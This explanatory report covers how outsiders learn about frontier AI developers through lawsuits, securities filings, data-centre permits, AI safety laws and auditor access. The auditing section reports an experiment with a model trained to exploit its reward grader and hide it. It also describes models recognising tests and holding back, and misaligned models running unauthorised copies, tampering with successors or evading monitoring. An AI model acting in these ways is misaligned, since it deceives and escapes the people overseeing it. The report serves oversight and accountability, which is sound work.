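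News reports also differ on which model was involved. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman. Other accounts of the testimony identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which came later. There may have been two incidents. Anyone who wants to rely on this evidence should read the transcript.

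OpenAI's lawyers used the same witnesses to make the opposite case. Campbell agreed, as her "speculative opinion", that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. Murati said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had feared the company would fall apart without him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). OpenAI argued throughout that Musk was trying to damage a competitor.

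Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun document" had emerged. The jurors mostly had to decide whom to believe.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a short summary of its conclusions in March 2024. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers excluded evidence about the investigation before the trial, according to Atkins (2026), *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial*. The full findings could be the best single account of what the directors knew about OpenAI's safety reviews.

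The trial ended on 18 May, when nine jurors found after about two hours' deliberation that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for his claims. They did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims from the bench. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. No court has decided whether Altman misled Murati or whether OpenAI neglected safety, so the evidence remains sworn statements that OpenAI's lawyers had the chance to challenge.

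### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

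- AI systems that improve themselves repeatedly
- developing AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. To sue under the competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups told the court they had diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from the companies' models. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

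Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) makes claims that go well beyond its evidence. Its introduction cites news articles, executives' public statements and a document that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator, but no internal documents from any of the five developers, which is normal for a complaint written before discovery.

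| Claim in the introduction | Source cited | What the source can support |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents attacked outside computer systems | *New York Times*, BBC and other news reports | That reporters found incidents; the companies' own logs would give much better detail |
| Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" | A 2024 Stanford article | That he made the remark, not that he was right |
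| Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25% | A 2025 news article | His opinion at the time |
| Insurers may be unable to cover an AI catastrophe | Anthropic's securities filing | The company's own formal warning to investors |
| The developers have no realistic plan to prevent harm | None | Nothing until the plaintiffs offer proof |

The last claim matters most and is the hardest for outsiders to check, because a developer might have a detailed plan that it has never published. The executives' quotations help the plaintiffs, since the companies can hardly deny that their leaders consider the risk serious. But a company can believe a technology is risky and still run it safely, so a judge will need evidence about how each company tests and contains its models.

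Discovery in this case could therefore produce safety tests, incident reports and internal arguments about whether to release a model, which earlier lawsuits missed. But the case would first have to survive the companies' requests to dismiss it, and a judge may well decide that regulating an entire industry is a job for legislators. Even if the case goes ahead, the documents would come under a protective order, and Meta's messages took 18 months to become public.

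Lawsuits can also prompt companies to disclose information outside court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson then said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The spokesperson made this statement to the press, not under oath.

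### Why court files give a lopsided picture

Lawsuits depend on legal claims, which correspond poorly to the risks of AI. US copyright law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully copied, so authors and publishers have a strong reason to pay for years of discovery. Someone who believes a company tested a dangerous model carelessly, but has suffered no loss, usually has no claim. Outsiders therefore know which pirate sites Anthropic used in 2021 but very little about how it decided a model was safe to release.

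More recent cases are somewhat more closely related to safety. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, and California sued in November over an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Records of safety testing would be relevant to these claims, but they would still reveal most about harms that have already happened.

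Settlements can stop disclosure abruptly. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the authors in *Bartz* and a class of other rights holders, about three months before a trial at which its executives would probably have testified about the downloads. The terms of other settlements can be secret. AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reported that when Apple settled a lawsuit with SpaceX's AI division in 2026, the judge would not let OpenAI, a defendant in the same case, see the terms.

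Disclosure sometimes continues after a settlement. In January 2026 the judge in *Bartz* unsealed thousands of pages, in which the *Washington Post* found an internal plan for the book-scanning project that Anthropic had wanted to keep quiet. Authors can also reject a class settlement and sue for themselves. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* reports that the journalist John Carreyrou did so, joining other writers in a suit against six AI companies. In June 2026 a larger group of writers filed *Shakespeare v Anthropic*, naming Amodei and Mann as defendants alongside the company. That case could go to trial, though it may mostly repeat what discovery in *Bartz* already found.

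Lawyers also choose exhibits that help them win. Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for emails that made Altman seem dishonest, but no reason to look for a safety review that went well. OpenAI's lawyers could respond with their own documents, so each side's selection partly corrects the other's. A judge can exclude a topic for both sides if she thinks it would distract the jury, as Gonzalez Rogers did with WilmerHale's investigation.

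Companies that expect lawsuits may write less down. The best evidence comes from the US government's antitrust case over Google's search engine, in which Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that the company had trained staff to avoid certain words and had for years let chat messages delete themselves after 24 hours by default. He criticised the lengths to which Google went to "avoid creating a paper trail". AI developers have now seen casual messages from Meta employees appear in newspapers, and some have probably told their own staff to be more careful.

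Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must keep relevant documents, and a judge can punish it for destroying them. From May to September 2025, an order from Judge Wang required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. But a company doesn't have to create a record of a decision that its executives made by phone.

Despite all this, a court can compel people inside a private company to answer questions, which no other public process described so far can do. OpenAI used to make departing employees promise not to criticise it or risk losing their shares, but dropped this practice after journalists exposed it in 2024. Such a promise can't excuse a witness from answering a subpoena. Murati had to respond to specific questions from hostile lawyers, with OpenAI's lawyers present, and could have been prosecuted for lying. Readers would have no comparable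 way to judge the same story if it came from an anonymous quotation in a magazine.

The value of that evidence depends on how long the facts stay relevant. Murati's account of a 2023 conversation became public in 2026, after OpenAI had released several generations of models and lost Murati and many of its safety staff. Her account is weak evidence of how the company reviews models now. It is much more useful for judging how far to trust Altman's assurances about safety, since he still runs the company.

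## What do AI companies have to file or publish themselves?

Securities law, local permitting rules and new AI safety laws require AI companies to release some information, and the companies volunteer more. Most of it is online, so nobody has to request it, but the safety laws also require reports that only officials see.

### What Anthropic had to tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The form covers the company's accounts, owners, major contracts and risks. Anyone can read it free on the SEC's website.

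Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The SEC allows this, but a company must publish the S-1 and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts pitching to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not read the filing until 26 October, 147 days after the announcement. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a record sale of $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

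The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains who controls the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that the founders lose this share if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the entity that holds it.

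Anthropic's S-1 is a starting point for finding out who could stop the company from releasing a dangerous model. The trust's majority on the board looks like the main safeguard, but the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Public shareholders can do very little.

Anthropic's accounts show that it took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, after a $974 million profit in the second quarter. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion in costs from matching donations, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

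Anthropic's promises of future spending on computing are harder to read, and three counts published within eight days differ widely:

| Total | Who counted | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* | Two groups of contracts in the October filing |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | All commitments he found in the same filing |
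| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, in its amended filing of 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases signed before and after 30 September |

Forlini's total excludes $125.2 billion in rent for data centres that Anthropic will lease from partners and deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion, though she mentions both. Adding them brings her figure to between $788 billion and $813 billion, so their exclusion probably explains why Mowshowitz's figure is higher.

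About $213.8 billion of the official total can still be cancelled or depends on conditions, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), an investor's note that draws on press reports. The other $680 billion or so is firm, but some of it is spread over as long as 20 years. Only $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026.

### How to read the risk warnings

Journalists paid most attention to the filing's risk warnings. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages on risks out of 335, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing. One of the listed risks is that AI systems could act harmfully "at scale without human intervention". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing.

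The length is weak evidence of danger. Lawyers write these sections to protect the company from investors who might later sue over a loss, so they mention almost anything that could go wrong. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger, mentioning extinction only briefly and treating control of its models as an ordinary engineering matter.

In the November amendment, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models improve. Rijo reports that meeting the definition could trigger extra safety rules. The warning was not in the October version. Because the SEC's website keeps every version, readers can compare them and see when a company changed its account.

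Anthropic based the warning on "internal estimates" that readers can't see. The SEC doesn't check them, and the filing's cover states that no regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy. Executives still have a strong reason to be careful, because investors can sue over false statements and a knowing lie can be a crime.

Securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. No rule specifically requires a developer to list its training data, the computing power behind a model or the results of its safety tests. Companies must attach major contracts to their filings, but they can black out terms that they keep private and that are unimportant to investors.

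Now that Anthropic is listed, it must also publish quarterly accounts and report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. If a model broke into someone else's computers, that could be a serious safety problem without being material to a company that earns $17 billion a quarter.

SEC staff usually send a company questions about its draft registration, and they publish the letters and replies no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. Anthropic's should appear in about mid-December 2026 or later.

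Private companies file much less. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, not the SEC, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. They showed an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion. Outsiders can sometimes learn about a private company from a business partner's filing. Months before Anthropic published its own filing, SpaceX's filing disclosed a computing contract under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month (Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*).

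### Estimating the size of a data centre

Anthropic reports its computing commitments in dollars. To estimate how many chips a developer can use, researchers look at the buildings.

A large data centre needs planning permission and a power connection. It usually also needs backup generators, which require air-pollution permits because they burn diesel or gas. Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists the records available in California, including air permits, generator registrations and environmental reviews. Operators usually size backup generators to carry most or all of a site's load, so their total capacity gives a rough estimate of how much power the site will use.

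The research group Epoch AI combines such records with satellite images. According to its *Methodology*, staff find sites through news and images, collect permits and company statements about them, and then use models to estimate power, computing capacity and cost. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment visible in satellite images helps staff estimate how much power a site uses.

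Crusoe, the builder of the data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, announced in March 2025 that the site would have eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts of power.

1. Cooling and electrical losses use part of the power. If the site draws 1.3 watts for every watt that reaches the computing equipment, about 920 of the 1,200 megawatts are left for computing.
2. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, the type planned for the site, draws about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. Networking and storage bring that to about 2 kilowatts.
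3. Dividing 920 megawatts by 2 kilowatts gives about 460,000 chips.

Crusoe designed each building for up to 50,000 chips, or 400,000 in total, so the estimate is 15% too high. Assuming 2.5 kilowatts per chip would give about 370,000, which is too low. Small changes in the assumptions can change the estimate by tens of thousands of chips.

At full speed, 400,000 of these chips can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and training a model might run at a third of that speed. The site would then take about three and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the amount above which California's AI safety law applies. In practice, a developer would rarely use every chip at a site for one training run.

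A permit can be misleading if read alone. *The Machine That Builds the Machine*, a newsletter article on AI infrastructure, cites the Texas environmental regulator's file on the Abilene site, which covers gas turbines with a capacity of about 360 megawatts, less than a third of the site's planned power. A reader who mistook this for the site's total power would estimate fewer than 140,000 chips.

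Researchers check such estimates in several ways:

- They compare power with chip counts where a company has published both. Most of Epoch AI's figures come from power and typical chip efficiency, but xAI disclosed the chips at its Colossus sites, so *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, treats those estimates as more certain.
- They look at newer images to see whether the builders kept to the schedule.
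- They revise the method. The newsletter article warns that Epoch AI changed how it estimates capacity after publishing some figures, so older numbers may be out of date.

Epoch AI's own team vets each data point, but outsiders would struggle to repeat all of the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

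Construction records can give early notice of a developer's plans. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (January 2026) reported build times from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November, found that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Costs are also visible during construction. TechSpot reported Epoch AI's estimate that Meta had already spent $18 billion building its Prometheus site in Ohio.

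None of these records shows whether the chips are training a new model, running experiments or answering customers' requests. The company named on a permit may also be a subsidiary or landlord rather than the AI developer that will use the building.

### What AI safety laws make developers publish

California, New York and the EU have passed laws that require information about the models themselves.

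California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks, how they protect unreleased models from theft, and who inside the company is responsible. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

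With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It may black out trade secrets or security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

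New York's RAISE Act will require something similar from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it to follow California's law. Outsiders have no records from it yet.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained power to enforce it a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the rule took effect. Under the Commission's template, the summary must list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, in most cases the top 10% by volume. The summaries are less detailed than what the copyright lawsuits produced, but they cover every new model, not just those in lawsuits.

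### What developers tell only officials

The same laws send the most sensitive information to governments:

| Law | What officials receive | What outsiders can get of it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company | Anonymised yearly summaries of incidents, from January 2027; the reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records act |
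| RAISE Act (New York) | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The office's yearly reports; records requests face the state's usual exemptions for trade secrets and security |
| AI Act (EU) | Technical documents on request; reports of serious incidents; for models posing "systemic risk", details of risk assessment | The Commission's list of models with systemic risk; other papers only if a request succeeds |

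Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services will not release a developer's incident report in response to a public records request. The public will get only a yearly summary, which must leave out information that would reveal trade secrets or endanger security. If only one developer reported an incident that year, it might still be easy to guess which one from the summary.

Outsiders may be able to get incident reports through FOIA. SB 53 lets state officials share the reports with the federal government, and a copy that reached a federal agency would be an agency record under FOIA. The agency could not use California's secrecy clause to withhold it under Exemption 3, which covers only federal statutes. It could probably still withhold the copy under Exemption 4, so a requester would have an argument for disclosure but would be unlikely to succeed.

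The definition of an incident also matters. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it results in death or injury. The EU's code of practice, a set of commitments that most large developers have signed to show they comply with the AI Act, requires a report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights, within five days. An attacker could steal a model without hurting anyone, and a developer might then have to tell Brussels but not Sacramento. (SB 53 does cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.)

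EU officials can also ask developers how much computing power they used in training, the figure that outsiders most often lack. Developers must keep technical documents that include this figure and the known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep this information confidential. Outsiders can still request it under the EU's access regulation, but requests for trade secrets held by a regulator are among the least likely to succeed.

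Signatories to the code also send the AI Office a safety report on each model with systemic risk. They have to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The full reports would be much more useful to outsiders than the training summaries, but they will probably stay private.

### How much companies disclose by choice

Most of what outsiders know about a model still comes from what its developer chooses to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023, scores companies on 100 kinds of information, from data sources and energy use to rules on what users may do.

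Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Seven of the 13 submitted reports on their own practices. The team gathered the information itself for the other six: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
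| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The best-known frontier developers scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

The overall average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. It may have fallen partly because the team rewrote many of the 100 criteria, added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, and had to research six companies that had not supplied reports. All three companies in the bottom group were among those six.

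Most of the companies that the index scored in 2024 also scored lower in 2025, though IBM improved. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2, an average of 15.5. The new criteria could explain some of this too, but not all, because companies also stopped publishing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025, though it still finished in the top group.

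Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effect. Many published test results but gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being more capable, so the published results are hard to interpret unless companies disclose this overlap.

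The new laws fill only some of these gaps. The EU's training summary covers data, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish how much computing power they used. A company earns a point on the index for a disclosure whether or not it is true, and outsiders usually can't check a safety claim without access to the developer.

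## What access do outside auditors need?

The access developers give auditors ranges from an ordinary customer account to a desk inside the company. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors who can only send a model prompts and read its answers will miss serious problems, and that anyone who publishes an audit should state what access they had.

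### Four levels of access

Casper and colleagues use the term "black-box access" for sending a model prompts and reading its answers. Customers have this access too, but a developer may give auditors an unreleased model or switch off its safety filters. Black-box access is enough to test whether a model can do something. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, gives them software tasks that take human experts a known length of time. It then works out a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) used this measure when it reviewed Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6. Success on a task is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a better prompt might have worked or the model might have recognised the test and held back.

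Grey-box access also lets auditors see part of what happens inside the model, often the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who only reads answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor with the probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words in order. The result is a minimum, because the model could word the same answer differently, and the calculation is harder for models that reason before answering. Rare answers matter when a model is widely used, because something that happens once in a million conversations would happen 10,000 times in ten billion.

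Some developers also let auditors read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Customers usually see a summary at most. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and the raw reasoning, so it could study whether AI agents might start running inside a company without permission. If a model writes in its reasoning that the task looks like a test, the auditor knows to discount a good result.

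White-box access lets the auditor examine a model's weights, watch its calculations as it answers, and retrain it. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but have been trained to refuse. These cases look the same from outside, but retraining helps to tell them apart. The auditor can retrain the model on examples in which the assistant never refuses, then ask again. If it now answers well, it already had the knowledge, and anyone who stole the weights could extract it the same way.

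Anthropic researchers tested the value of deeper access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden aim, while the team that could only query the model did not. That fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but the test covered only one model and four teams. We also can't tell whether the weights or the data helped more, because the successful teams had both.

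Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, such as training records, code, internal test results, logs and staff. Auditors need it to judge what the company does. For instance, METR (2026) reviewed a claim in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had cited a survey about use of the model. METR found flaws that nobody could have discovered by questioning the model. The sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much, and Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a "no".

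Later work has added a point about timing. In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the group, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons why testing the final version shortly before release is not enough:

- Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor.
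- Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm.
- Models increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

Apollo Research wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The first two reasons are still hard to rebut. An auditor who receives a finished model cannot tell what an earlier version did inside the company, or whether anybody was watching it.

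### How access changed one auditor's conclusions

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk at least five times since October 2025, with different access each time. The first was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

| Published | What METR reviewed | What METR saw |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would sabotage work | Drafts with and without redactions, internal documents, written answers, interviews with staff |
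| March 2026 | The same risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
| May 2026 | The risk from AI that automates research, in the February report | The report and some other non-public material |
| October 2026 | The risk from misaligned models, in the August report | The internal version of the report only |
| November 2026 | The risk from AI that automates research, in the August report | The private version of the report and extensive other data |

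The May review shows that deep access does not always determine an auditor's conclusion. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed in the end because its own tests suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one.

The October review was harder to settle that way. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page public version.

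METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and its training of the models. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that the methods behind the judgement would detect a higher risk.

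The internal report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring, which is meant to catch models misbehaving, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic did disclose some failures, including that staff had overlooked a gap in one of its safety filters for eleven months. Withholding details of gaps in monitoring is also reasonable, since anyone trying to evade it could use them. But readers of the public version could not tell that the missing examples made the monitoring look worse.

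The review had limits of its own. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight and worked only from what Anthropic had written. They could judge whether the company's reasoning followed from its evidence, but if Anthropic's staff had missed an incident, the reviewers would have missed it too. Anthropic could also have redacted the review or blocked it altogether. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes of wording and method in response to its comments. (With much deeper access, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own internal agents and found gaps, as METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* in October 2026.)

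By November, METR had far more access to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

The private report showed why the public one could mislead. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Both descriptions are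 true, but most readers of the public one would have imagined a lower number.

METR could share its conclusions more easily than the evidence for them. It wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to list, in general terms, what it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it the evidence readers would most want to see.

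These two reviews suggest a trade-off between how much auditors see and how much of it they can publish. Anthropic cut nothing from the review in which METR saw one document. In the other, METR saw much more and could publish its conclusions but less than half of its best evidence.

### Freedom to publish

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independent evaluators "employee-like" access. Auditors who work inside a company on these terms are called embedded evaluators.

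Anthropic began first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can no longer veto their conclusions.

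OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce and the company Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explain what those two groups agreed to.

| Auditor and developer | Scale | What the developer can keep out | What the auditor can still disclose |
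|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October 2026 | Three authors, one document | Anything, including the whole review | Whether Anthropic made redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Several kinds of non-public data | Any non-public information | That redactions took place, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions, and which questions it couldn't assess |
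| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how that affected the conclusions |

Apollo Research's first argument was that some of the worst risks appear inside the company before release, so the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a large restriction. Transluce will examine at least one internal model, but its public report can cover only released ones. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is still part of the organisation Transluce is assessing.

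Transluce warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. One reason is limited contact with staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

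Interviews matter because staff can tell auditors about things they didn't think to ask. But under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it another way. If OpenAI won't confirm it, the evaluators may report the refusal and how it limits their conclusions. The rule has some merit, since employees can be wrong and rumours are poor evidence, but it also gives the company a say over the testimony most likely to embarrass it.

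In reply, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz thinks outsiders should welcome the programme, which OpenAI created voluntarily, but recognise that it falls short of what Sam Altman promised on 12 September. That seems right, at least until OpenAI and Transluce settle the terms of the broader assessment they plan for early 2027.

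Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict. She points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies' claims on the subject are too vague to verify, so she would rather see auditors investigate like scientists and show their work. Rival companies could then copy what works, scientists outside the industry could join the argument, and readers could tell competent auditors from those who go easy on the company.

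She accepts that redactions make complete openness impossible, and this also applies to METR. Its November assessment shows how far short of complete openness an auditor can fall, even with an explicit right to describe what is missing.

### Time, computing power and money

An auditor with generous access can still run out of time. OpenAI at first planned for METR to spend two days on its premises investigating the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, then invited the team back twice because the data the team had seen were too limited. Apollo Research has four months, which should allow it to look at training, testing and internal use. Six weeks is short for Transluce, which has to review many transcripts and OpenAI's own tests while also running experiments.

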